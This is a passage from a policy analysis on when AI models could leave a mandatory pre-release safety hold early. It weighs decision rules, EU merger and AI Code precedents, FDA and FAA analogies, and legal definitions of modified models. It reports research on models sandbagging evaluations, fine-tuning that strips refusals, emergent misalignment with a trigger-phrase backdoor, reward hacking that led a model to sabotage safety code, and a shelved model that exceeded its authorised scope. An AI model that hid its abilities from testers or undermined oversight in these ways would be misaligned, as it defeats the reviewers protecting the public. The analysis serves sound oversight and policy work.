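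The probability p that a cleared model is dangerous depends on how many dangerous models the screen catches. If 20 of 1,000 models are dangerous, a screen that catches 80% of them and clears 90% of the harmless ones will clear 4 dangerous models and 882 harmless ones. So p is 4 out of 886, or about 0.45%.

| Screen | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | p | p × s × L | Decision |
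|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 980 | 2% | $100 million | Continue |
| Catches 80% | 4 | 882 | 0.45% | $22.6 million | Continue |
| Catches 90% | 2 | 882 | 0.23% | $11.3 million | End early |

Both screens would clear nearly nine in ten models, but only passing the better one justifies ending a model's hold. Each screen also flags 98 harmless models, which have to stay on hold.

The decision changes at a catch rate of about 82%, and a reviewer is unlikely to know its screen's rate that precisely. To measure it, the reviewer would have to test the screen on models it already knows are dangerous, and there may be very few of those. If it had ten and the screen caught nine, the true rate could plausibly be anything from about 55% to nearly 100%. The size of the loss, L, is even less certain. If L were $20 billion, the expected loss with the better screen would be $22.6 million, and the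 hold would continue. The developer is the obvious source for D, but it has a reason to exaggerate.

A reviewer can use estimates this rough to identify clear cases, but not to settle close ones. If the speech model's weakness at hacking brings p down to 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is $50,000, and even a hundredfold error would not change the answer.

The rule also treats the remaining 20 days as a single block, which can give the wrong answer because reviewers presumably run their most promising tests first. Suppose that, of the 50% chance of finding a missed danger, 30 percentage points come from the next five days and 20 from the fifteen days after that. With the better screen, five more days would cost $5 million and prevent an expected loss of $6.8 million, so they are worthwhile even though the reviewer would release the model today under the rule. If the reviewer finds nothing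 in those five days, it should then release the model, because the last fifteen days would cost $15 million and prevent an expected loss of about $4.5 million. The reviewer should therefore apply the rule to shorter waits as well, and again whenever new results come in.

A low s can also end a hold, even if the model is dangerous. If the reviewer has no useful tests left, s is zero and extending the same hold would achieve nothing. Under this rule, a reviewer with poor tests would therefore release more models early than one with good tests. If p is still high when the tests run out, the reviewer needs better tests, stronger safeguards or, if the law allows it, the power to refuse clearance.

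The example set B at zero. Suppose instead that hospitals are patching flaws that the new model is known to find, and that 20 more days are worth $25 million to them. The hold should then continue even if p is zero, because $25 million exceeds the $20 million cost of waiting. If a hold exists to let defenders prepare, a safe-looking result doesn't justify early release unless the tests also reduce B by showing that defenders have nothing new to patch. A test in which the model refuses to look for flaws does not show this, since attackers may later find a way past the refusal.

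### How far short tests can be trusted

A screen can miss a dangerous model if the model detects that it is being evaluated and underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. The Code's definition of deception includes this behavior, and developers must use test methods that make it less likely. The Code gives no figure for how often sandbagging happens, but the decision rule can show how much a low rate would matter.

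If one dangerous model in ten recognises the test and hides its abilities completely, the screen that would otherwise catch 90% of dangerous models catches 81%. The expected loss from ending the hold early then rises from $11.3 million to $21.4 million, which is just enough to justify holding the model for the full period.

That assumes the remaining tests are as likely to expose a danger the model hid as one the screen missed by accident. If a model can recognise the quick tests, it may well recognise longer tests of the same kind. Suppose the remaining tests find half of the dangers missed by accident but none of those the model hid. The expected benefit of waiting falls to about $10.2 million, and the rule again favours early release, although the model is no safer. To counter sandbagging, the reviewer would do better to use methods that are harder for the model to fool than to spend more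 days on similar tests. The Code mentions some that could help, such as further training to draw out hidden abilities, and access to the model's written reasoning and internal activity. A reviewer that only has a login to the developer's service may be unable to use them.

Results also depend on how hard testers try to draw out a model's abilities, which they call elicitation. They can rewrite the instructions, give the model tools and software that lets it work in steps, or let it use more computing power on each problem. A determined attacker will do the same. If a model succeeds at a break-in on 2% of attempts, a tester who allows one attempt will nearly always record a failure, but an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. The tester's result, though accurate, would badly understate the danger.

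The Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code requires developers to be at least as good at eliciting a model's capabilities as the people likely to misuse it. They must also test the model with the tools customers are expected to give it. Test teams need enough engineering help to find software bugs and refusals that could artificially lower a score. A broken test and a harmless model can look alike in a summary, so someone has to read the record of what the model did.

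The Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an appropriate testing period for most risks and test methods. That is about four weeks, which is nearly all of a 30-day hold and longer than the 21 calendar days in Senator Warner's July bill. The period includes designing and debugging the tests, so a reviewer with tests ready to run could finish sooner. That would be harder with a new kind of model, because the existing tests might not work on it.

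The Code also provides for quicker, often automated tests at various points in a model's lifecycle. Developers use the results to decide whether to look more closely, but they must still complete the full assessment before a model first goes on sale. Ending a hold based on quick tests alone would mean relying on those tests more than the Code does.

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, are also poor at comparing models that get nearly everything right. Suppose last year's model scored 97 out of 100 on a hacking benchmark and the new one scores 98. The new model might also solve hundreds of harder problems that last year's model could not, and the benchmark contains none of those. The scores can show that both models are above a threshold, but not that the new one is no more dangerous than the old one, so a screen that depends on comparison needs problems that the older model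 fails.

### Listed categories in EU merger review

The decision rule leaves much to the reviewer's judgement. The EU's simplified merger procedure relies more on a published list, which companies can check their deal against before they file. The American agencies decide on early termination case by case.

The European Commission, which reviews large mergers in the EU, introduced the simplified procedure in 2000 and extended it in 2013 and 2023. More than 90% of notified mergers raise no competition concerns, according to *The 2023 Merger Simplification Package* (Sanchez Carrillo, Vanhollebeke et al., 2023). The procedure is meant to identify most of these from a few facts, mainly market share, the companies' portion of sales in a given market.

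| Type of deal | Simplified by default | Simplified if the Commission agrees |
|---|---|---|
| The companies don't compete or have any supply relationship | Yes | Not needed |
| The companies compete | Combined share below 20% | 20–25% |
| One company operates in a market that supplies the other's | Shares below 30% | 30–35% |
| Joint venture with limited business in Europe | Turnover and assets below €100 million | €100–150 million |

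The table leaves out some narrower categories. The third column shows what the 2023 notice calls flexibility clauses, which companies have to ask to use.

The companies must meet the market-share limits under every plausible definition of the market. Otherwise a maker of expensive running shoes could call its market "footwear" and report a tiny share. A reviewer of an AI release could similarly require the model to stay below the threshold under every reasonable way of running the test, including the one that best brings out its abilities.

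Companies whose deals qualify fill in a shorter form, mostly multiple-choice questions and tables, and the Commission does not carry out a full market investigation. Sanchez Carrillo and colleagues report that the Commission usually decides these cases around working day 16, compared with day 25 for an ordinary deal approved without conditions. The whole process, including discussions before filing, is more than five weeks shorter on average.

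A deal that meets the limits does not always get the shorter procedure, because the notice lists circumstances that can send it back to full review. The Commission might investigate if fewer than three competitors with shares above 5% would remain, or if one company is an important innovator or was planning to enter the other's market. Wolters Kluwer's *The 2023 EU Merger Simplification Package* (2023) describes two exclusions added in 2023, one for significant minority stakes in competing companies and one for valuable assets such as patents, a large user base or commercially useful data. Market share may not reflect any of these circumstances. For example, a company with no sales yet could have a product in development that threatens the market leader.

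The list of exclusions is not exhaustive, as McDermott Will & Emery's *EU Commission Adopts New Merger Simplification Package* (2023) notes. The opening of the notice, which Europalov's *Retningslinjer om forenklet prosedyre for fusjonskontroll* (2023) reproduces, allows the Commission to investigate even a deal that fits one of the categories. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/914* (2023), the review period for a materially incomplete, incorrect or misleading filing does not start until the complete information arrives. An AI hold could apply the same rule to a developer that left out an unfavourable test result.

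Lawyers disagree about how much discretion the Commission should have. The Wolters Kluwer article calls for a more "black and white" approach, because companies still can't be sure they will get the simplified procedure. Macfarlanes' *EU Commission adopts merger control simplification package* (2023) likewise reports that it has been hard to predict when the Commission would go back to a full review. But White & Case's *European Commission trims merger procedures, leaving scope for a further trim* welcomes the flexibility clauses, which help harmless deals that narrowly miss the limits. Developers would probably have the same mixed feelings about an AI list. A firm limit would help them plan a launch, but those whose models scored just above it would want some flexibility.

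The European Commission now reviews most mergers under its simplified procedure. Its *Report on Competition Policy 2025* (2026) counts 325 merger decisions in 2025, 88% of them adopted under that procedure. The Commission had expected at least 80% when it revised the rules in 2023. Among mergers approved without conditions in the initial review, the procedure's share grew from 47% (141 of 299) in 2001, its first full year, to 90% (351 of 390) in 2024 (European Commission, 2025).

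There is less evidence on whether the Commission has missed harmful mergers this way. Sanchez Carrillo and colleagues cite an evaluation that found the 2013 expansion had not made merger control less effective, but the Commission was evaluating its own work. From 1990 to May 2025, it revoked only one approval from an initial review, in 1999, before the simplified procedure existed. The lack of revocations since then could mean the later approvals were sound, or that officials rarely went back to check.

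A reviewer of AI releases could not simply write a similar list. The Commission bases its categories on long experience of ordinary cases, and it carried out an evaluation, an impact assessment and several consultations before changing them in 2023. The link between market share and the power to raise prices is also fairly well understood. There is no comparable record of which test scores go with harmful AI releases. An early list would have to be short and cautious, and perhaps cover only hosted models that stay well below every danger threshold even without safeguards.

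From the start, an AI reviewer could divide its time among risks as the European Commission does among markets in a merger review. When a merger that affects several markets goes through the normal procedure, the Commission can still assess the harmless ones briefly and concentrate on the rest. Similarly, if a model is clearly poor at biology but strong at hacking, the reviewer could finish with biology in the first week and spend the remaining days on hacking. This would improve the review, though the developer could not release the model any sooner.

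### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU Code

The EU Code gives lighter treatment to "similarly safe or safer" models, meaning those that pose no more risk than an earlier model. A developer has to establish this separately for each risk, so a model can qualify for cyberattack risk but not for manipulation risk.

The developer begins by choosing a safe reference model for the comparison. The reference must either have been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, with its report already at the AI Office, the EU body that oversees the Code, or have been on the market before the Code's safety chapter came out in July 2025. The developer must also have no good reason to think the reference is unsafe, and must know enough about how it works. Under the Code, the developer is presumed to know enough about its own models, and about any others for which it has the weights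 and all the information a full assessment would need. A competitor's hosted model would rarely qualify.

The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The developer has looked for ways the model could cause the harm in question, and foresees none that differ materially from those for the reference model.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on up-to-date lightweight benchmarks of both general ability and the dangerous skill. The developer may disregard a minor increase if it does not materially raise the risk.
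- The developer knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially increase the risk, and has no other reason to expect an increase.

The developer must allow a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge of the reference model. Its report to the AI Office must explain how both models meet their conditions, how the developer ran and scored the tests, and how it drew out the model's abilities. The report must also include all relevant test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The AI Office can ask for more samples. The samples let an official see whether a low score came from a weak model or a broken test.

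Suppose the company with the speech model uses its previous model as the reference. The new model scores lower on every hacking test and has no new tools, so it may well qualify as low-risk for cyberattacks. For manipulation, the company would have to consider whether the new model could telephone thousands of people in the voices of their relatives. If the previous model only produced text, that is a materially different way of causing harm, and the benchmark scores would not be enough to show that the new model is low-risk.

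If a model qualifies for a given risk, the developer does not have to get independent outside evaluators to test it for that risk before release, or offer such evaluators free access afterwards. If the model qualifies for every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly report updates that the Code requires for a developer's most capable models. The developer still has to identify the risks, run the benchmarks and write the initial report.

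The category saves the developer work but doesn't shorten a wait, because the Code has no pre-release hold. The developer decides whether its own model qualifies. It normally has to give the AI Office the report by the day of release, but it can take up to 15 more business days if the office has received an interim version and considers the developer to be acting in good faith. A US reviewer could use the same qualifying conditions to decide on early termination, but it would need the evidence during the hold and should make the decision itself.

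The conditions have weaknesses that would matter more in that role. The benchmarks are lightweight, so they are open to all the problems with short tests. The ceiling problem is especially serious because the method depends on comparison. The alternative for older models also allows a reference model that nobody has fully assessed under the Code. When the chapter was published, its chairs named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro among the most advanced models on the EU market. Each developer could in principle use its own model as a reference without having put it through the full process.

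If a reference model loses its status, perhaps because someone discovers a danger in it, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. The Code does not automatically suspend sales of the newer model in the meantime. Six months may be reasonable for replacing missing paperwork. But if the reference model turned out to be good at attacking hospitals, a reviewer that had released a similar model from its hold early would want to re-examine that model within days.

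## Minor variants of models already reviewed

Developers often retrain released models on new data, connect them to new tools and sell smaller versions of them. A full hold for every change could take up nearly all of a reviewer's time. For a minor variant of a cleared model, the reviewer has to decide how much of the old review still applies, which depends mostly on what the developer changed.

### What an earlier review still establishes

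Developers make smaller versions of a model mainly by compressing it, for example by storing its weights less precisely, or by distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate the original's answers. The original's review gives a rough upper limit on the abilities of both kinds, since a compressed model seldom gains abilities and a distilled one learns mainly from the original.

A distilled model can perform nearly as well as the larger model whose outputs it was trained on. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it also trained several much smaller models on about 800,000 examples produced with R1. One of them, about a twentieth of R1's size, scored 72.6% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 79.8% for R1.

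The review of the original model doesn't show whether the smaller model will refuse the same requests, because that depends on the smaller model's own training. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that a student model could pick up its teacher's harmful tendencies from lists of numbers with no visible connection to those tendencies, provided both models started from the same base. A smaller model also runs on cheaper hardware, so if the developer publishes the weights, more people can use it unsupervised.

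Further training is harder to judge. Fine-tuning trains a finished model on extra examples, such as the insurance letters in the first section. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for good results on tasks. A few thousand letters are unlikely to make a model much better at hacking, so the old capability scores probably remain a fair guide. Long reinforcement learning on programming problems might well improve its hacking, so the reviewer would need new scores.

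Old results on refusals are unreliable after any further training. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) removed much of the safety training from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Ordinary, harmless training data also weakened its refusals, though less severely. Training a model on an insurer's letters could therefore make it less safe without anyone intending it.

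New tools and longer running times can greatly increase what a model achieves without changing its weights. In *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) surveyed techniques such as giving a model a web browser or software that lets it work in steps. Most of these techniques improved benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute (the amount of calculation used in training) would have. The old review still covers what the model did with the tools the reviewer gave it. But a reviewer who tested the model for an hour without internet access learned little about a version that can browse the web for two days.

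Developers can also change the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's first message. A new prompt can't teach the model much, so the old capability results still hold if the reviewer tried a wide range of prompts. But it can change the model's ordinary behaviour, so earlier results about that behaviour may not hold. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. The company blamed an update, active for 16 hours, that had given the bot outdated instructions, including one about not being afraid to offend people. It said the update was independent of the underlying language model.

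A developer can offer the same weights with looser safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, are one model with two levels of safeguards. A reviewer that has tested only the more restricted version knows how well those restrictions work but may know little about what the model can do without them. If it has also tested the model with the safeguards off, it already has the capability results for the looser version, but it still needs to check who will get access and whether the remaining safeguards work.

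New tools, new prompts and looser safeguards don't change a model's weights, so a reviewer could cover them during the first hold by testing the model with the best available tools, many different prompts and no filters. The reviewer would record the conditions under which the results apply, and later variants within those conditions would need little more than a check that the weights are the same. The first review would take longer, and a developer that plans to offer only a simple chatbot might reasonably object to the extra work.

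### Small updates with large effects

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The company expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. Users soon noticed that the chatbot was flattering them and endorsing bad ideas. OpenAI adjusted the system prompt late on 27 April and the next day began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

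In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained what had gone wrong. The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but together they may have made the model too eager to please. The update did well in the company's standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for flattery, and the company released the update.

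A government hold would probably have missed this problem too. A reviewer testing whether the model helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons would have had little reason to measure flattery, and running the same tests for longer would not have revealed it. But the episode shows that a reviewer can infer little from a developer's sincere belief that an update is minor. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after its launch. Full 30-day holds for all five would have totaled 150 days, so the pressure for a shorter track would be strong.

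Fine-tuning can also have a more serious kind of side effect. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and did not warn the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as recommending that AI enslave humans or giving dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave none on the same questions.

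The insecure code alone did not explain the result. When the researchers changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the model did not become misaligned in this way. It seems to have learned something about the intention behind the answers as well as their content. A reviewer who checked only the variant's coding would have missed the wider misalignment.

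The team also trained a version that wrote insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared in the request. It gave misaligned answers when the trigger was present and otherwise seemed normal, so a tester who didn't know the phrase could easily have cleared it.

Later work suggests the finding isn't specific to one model or dataset. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. It appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found an internal pattern associated with the effect, and could usually reverse the effect by training on a few hundred good examples. Reviewers with access to a model's internal activity might be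 able to check variants quickly by monitoring for such a pattern.

These experiments used deliberately bad data, which a responsible developer would try to keep out. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, came closer to ordinary development. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning in some of the company's real training environments. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to behave badly in other ways, such as trying to sabotage safety research code. Standard safety training made it behave well in conversations, but some of the misalignment remained when it worked on longer tasks with tools, so a short screen of chat questions would have missed it.

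In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, whose name suggests a small update, after it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The model was due for release in October. Version numbers have no agreed meaning, so the step from 6 to 6.1 is weak evidence of how much new training the model had. A reviewer would need GPT-6 Astra's results on the same tests to tell whether the update had caused the problem.

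The amount of training in an update is a poor guide to its effects, which is a problem for laws that use that amount to decide which models need attention. This does not mean that most updates are dangerous, since developers change their models constantly and researchers deliberately study unusual cases.

### Legal tests for a substantial modification

California and New York already have laws that distinguish a modified model from a new one. Both require a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a model, but neither imposes a hold. A change the laws don't cover goes unreported. If Congress used the same wording in a mandatory hold, that change would also go unreviewed.

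The Californian law (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) requires a report for a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". It doesn't define "substantially modified", but each large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it decides when a model is "substantially modified enough" to need a report. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law's general approach as trusting companies to design their own risk practices while public bodies verify their claims.

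JD Supra's legal article *California SB 53* advises developers to define "substantial modification" in their internal policies, and mentions fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A large developer that puts its definition in its published framework must comply with it, but can change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. A company could, for example, define the term by a model's scores on dangerous skills, then retrain the model in a way that weakens its refusals without changing those scores. Under that definition, the new version would need no report.

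California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to some of the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether people outside the company can verify that a model or developer is covered. That would be a useful standard for modifications too, but AGORA's text lists only "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" as definitions for the department to assess.

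New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses almost the same test as California and also leaves large developers to explain how they apply it. But the law gives the state's financial regulator broad power to make rules, including on additional reporting (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026), so the regulator might be able to narrow developers' discretion without a new statute.

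Both states also define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or individual calculations, including those used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. If a company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and adds 2 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning, the total reaches 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the model is covered. Counting later training closes a loophole, but the threshold only determines whether a model is a frontier model, not whether a change to an existing frontier model is substantial.

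A distilled model can fall below the size threshold even if it has learned many of the same dangerous skills as the large model it imitates. Suppose a developer uses 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train a large model, then 5 × 10²⁴ to train a small one to imitate it. Training the small model takes only a twentieth of the threshold. New York's original law covered models derived from a frontier model through distillation, but Cooley explains that the amended version dropped that provision to match California.

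The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced, treats modifications differently. It counts later training towards its own threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but it defines a substantial modification as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that makes a catastrophic risk assessment necessary. The bill's examples are adding a feature, letting customers fine-tune the model and releasing its weights.

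Those examples cover changes that a test based on training would miss, since publishing weights requires no training. The definition works less well when a developer retrains a model and offers it through the same website with the same features, because only the model has changed, not how the company deploys it. The bill also requires a report for a "new" model, which might cover the retrained version, but it doesn't define when an updated model becomes new.

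The definition is also somewhat circular, because a developer may not know whether a change requires a risk assessment until it has done some of the assessment. The bill would leave the Commerce Department to resolve this by setting criteria within 180 days of enactment.

The definition would matter more under the Gottheimer-Lawler bill, where "substantial modifications", as MeriTalk puts it, would trigger an NSA review. The Commerce Department would write regulations for covered models in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials, and could presumably define the phrase in them. If those regulations compared each update only with the previous one, a long series of small updates could avoid review.

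Other proposals use similar wording. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a draft of the Great American AI Act that would require a transparency report for a new frontier model or one with a substantial modification. Anthropic's proposal for a federal transparency standard likewise calls for updates when models are "substantially modified". The phrase may be popular because it lets drafters put off the difficult decision of how much change counts as substantial.

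The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on the AI Act say that a company modifying someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company doesn't know the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold. The guidelines generally treat the original developer's own later training as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the one-third test doesn't determine when that developer's updates need a fresh assessment.

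A threshold set at a fixed fraction of the original training compute is easy to apply but misses nearly all fine-tuning. In a hypothetical example, a company fine-tunes a model with 200 billion parameters on 6,000 examples, each 500 tokens (word fragments) long. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so one pass takes 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10⁶), or about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. If the original training used 10²⁶ operations, the company would need roughly nine million times as much fine-tuning to reach one third of that. Betley and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour with 6,000 examples.

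| Law or proposal | Test for a modification | Who applies it | A change it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | "substantially modified version" | The developer, under its own framework | Retraining that weakens refusals, if the framework considers only capability |
| New York RAISE Act | Nearly the same as California | The developer, subject to any state rules | A distilled model below the compute threshold |
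| FRONTIER Act | "significant change in how such model is deployed" | The developer, under federal criteria | Retrained weights behind an unchanged service |
| Gottheimer-Lawler | "substantial modifications", in MeriTalk's description | Depends on the bill and regulations | A series of small updates, if each is compared only with the last |
| EU guidelines | More than a third of the original training compute | The company modifying the model | A small fine-tune with harmful side effects |

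Compute is a useful measure because outsiders can check it more easily than a judgement about risk. But a reviewer who used it alone would miss new tools, new prompts and looser safeguards. A better rule for a hold would probably require notice of any change to the weights, tools or safeguards, and base the amount of review on test results. Developers would have to send many more notices, though most could be short.

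### Drift through a chain of variants

An exemption rule that compares each variant only with the version it replaces can miss a large cumulative change. Suppose a reviewer exempts any variant that scores no more than 10% higher on a hacking test than its predecessor. A developer then releases ten variants in a row, each scoring 5% higher than the last. All ten qualify, but the tenth scores about 63% higher than the original model (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63).

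The remedy is to compare every variant with the baseline model, the last version that went through a full review. Under the same 10% limit, the first variant would qualify. The second would score 10.25% above the baseline and need a full review. If it passed that review, it would become the new baseline.

Comparing each variant with the baseline also makes differences easier to detect. Suppose the original model succeeds in 40% of its attempts to break into a practice network. If the next version's success rate is 5% higher in relative terms, or 42%, a tester would need about 9,500 attempts with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. After ten such increases, the success rate is about 65%, and about 60 attempts with each model would be enough to detect the difference from the original. A reviewer that compared only neighbouring versions,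 with 200 attempts each, could truthfully report no significant difference every time.

A reviewer can compare a variant with its baseline only if the developer keeps a working copy of the older model. Testers improve their methods, so a score from March may not be comparable with one from November, and the reviewer would need to run both models through the November tests. If the older model does better on those tests than it did in its original review, the reviewer may have to reconsider the baseline too.

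Comparing scores can also miss changes that are harmless separately but dangerous together. A developer might release one variant with a web browser and another with looser safeguards, and both might stay within the limit. A third variant with both changes could search for vulnerable systems and then comply with requests to attack them. The reviewer should test the combination, even after clearing each change separately.

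### Medical devices and chains of similarity

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been comparing new medical devices with old ones since 1976. Most moderate-risk devices reach the market through the 510(k) process. The manufacturer must notify the FDA at least 90 days before marketing the device, and the FDA clears the device if it is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. The manufacturer usually doesn't have to run a clinical trial.

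A company that changes its own cleared medical device needs a new clearance if the change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", under 21 CFR 807.81. The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change to an Existing Device* (2017) tells manufacturers to compare the changed device with the version the agency most recently cleared, even if they have made smaller changes since. This resembles the baseline rule. But the FDA may have cleared that version because it resembled an earlier device, and may have cleared the earlier device in the same way. Each clearance resets the comparison without requiring a full study of safety.

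*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces one such chain from DePuy's ASR XL, a metal hip implant, back through 95 earlier devices over more than five decades. The FDA cleared the ASR XL without requiring a clinical trial of the complete device. DePuy recalled it worldwide in 2010, after data showed that about one in eight patients needed another operation within five years.

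Wider evidence on 510(k) is mixed. *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011) examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA considered the most serious. Of these, 71% involved devices cleared through 510(k), and 19% involved devices that had gone through the more demanding premarket approval process. This doesn't show that 510(k) devices are riskier, because far more devices go through 510(k).

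*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia and colleagues, 2023) found that devices were about six times as likely to have a recall of the most serious kind if their predicates had had one. Part of this link may exist because some kinds of device are more dangerous than others. Still, the finding suggests that a reviewer should check what has happened to the baseline since its clearance before comparing anything with it.

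Under a newer FDA option for AI devices, such as software that looks for tumours in scans, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. According to the FDA's final guidance of December 2024, the plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their possible benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, it might retrain the software on images from new scanners, provided accuracy on a fixed set of cases never falls below an agreed level.

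An AI reviewer could do something similar during a full hold. The developer of the insurance model might propose a plan to fine-tune the cleared model on business correspondence, with the same safeguards and no new tools. After each change, it would run agreed tests for refusals, hacking skill and misalignment, and compare the results with the baseline. Variants that passed could leave the hold at once, while a change outside the plan would need its own review.

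The main difficulty is that no fixed set of tests can cover everything a general-purpose model might do, whereas the FDA can ask whether a scan reader still finds tumours accurately. Emergent misalignment, for example, appeared in conversations unrelated to the training task. A change plan would therefore work best for narrow changes to hosted models, and the developer should have to add new tests when researchers discover new side effects. Evidence from medical devices may not help much yet, since their change plans are too recent to have a long safety record.

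### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators face a similar decision when a manufacturer updates an old aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the first Boeing 737 in 1967 and approved the 737 MAX 8 in March 2017 as an amendment to the same certificate. Under 14 CFR 21.19, a manufacturer needs a new certificate only if a change is "so extensive that a substantially complete investigation of compliance" is necessary. An amendment lets the FAA focus on what has changed, and some unchanged parts can continue to meet older standards.

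The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which affected how it handled in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, faulty readings from a single sensor activated MCAS repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total. Regulators grounded the MAX, and the FAA did not let it return to service until November 2020.

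Boeing initially presented MCAS to the FAA as a modification of an existing system, according to a 2020 report by the US Department of Transportation's inspector general. The early version could move the aircraft's horizontal stabiliser, a control surface on the tail, by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later increased that limit to 2.5 degrees. FAA flight-test staff knew about the increase, but key certification engineers told the inspector general that they did not.

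The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, examined the certification in 2019. It found that the FAA's process for changed aircraft did not adequately consider how individual changes affected the whole aircraft, including its systems and crew. It also found that the FAA had not evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function.

The amendment process made it easier to treat MCAS as a small addition to a familiar aircraft, but the crashes don't prove that Boeing should have needed a new certificate. The FAA had approved the previous generation of the 737 as an amendment too, and that generation had a good safety record. A full review might also have accepted the mistaken assumption in Boeing's safety analysis that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an MCAS failure.

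An AI developer could describe a variant accurately on the first day of a hold and then change it before release. The reviewer should therefore test the final version with the tools and safeguards customers will get, and require a new notice if the developer later changes the model, tools or safeguards.

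## Urgent safety patches

A hold on a safety patch prolongs the harm the patch is meant to stop, unless the developer shuts the faulty model down in the meantime. A shutdown would also cut off innocent customers, including some who use the model to defend their networks.

In the decision rule for low-risk releases, D was the cost of each day of delay. For a patch, D also includes the damage the unrepaired model does each day. Suppose a flaw causes $3 million of damage a day, so a 30-day hold on the fix would cost $90 million. Suppose also that the fix might introduce a new danger that would cost $5 billion, and that the hold has a 50% chance of revealing it. If the chance of a new danger is 1 in 200, waiting is worth $12.5 million, and the fix should go out at once. If the chance is 1 in 20, waiting is worth $125 million, and the reviewer should keep the hold. The decision therefore depends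 heavily on the type of fix and how likely it is to introduce a new danger.

The case for releasing a patch quickly is strongest for hosted models, because every user gets the repaired version as soon as the developer installs it. If the developer has published the weights, attackers can keep using the copies they already have, so rushing out a repaired version prevents less harm.

The White House's unpublished framework may have a rule for patches, but the nearest public federal guidance is a set of ten voluntary practices published on 16 October by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The practices cover cases where AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, exceed their instructions during training or testing. Before restarting such an agent, a company should check that its monitors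 and shutdown mechanisms work, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. But National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that the agencies count an action as instructed if an attacker prompted it. A model that writes attack code for a malicious user would therefore fall outside their main definition. NIST is considering separate guidance on misuse and malfunction, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

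### Four kinds of fix

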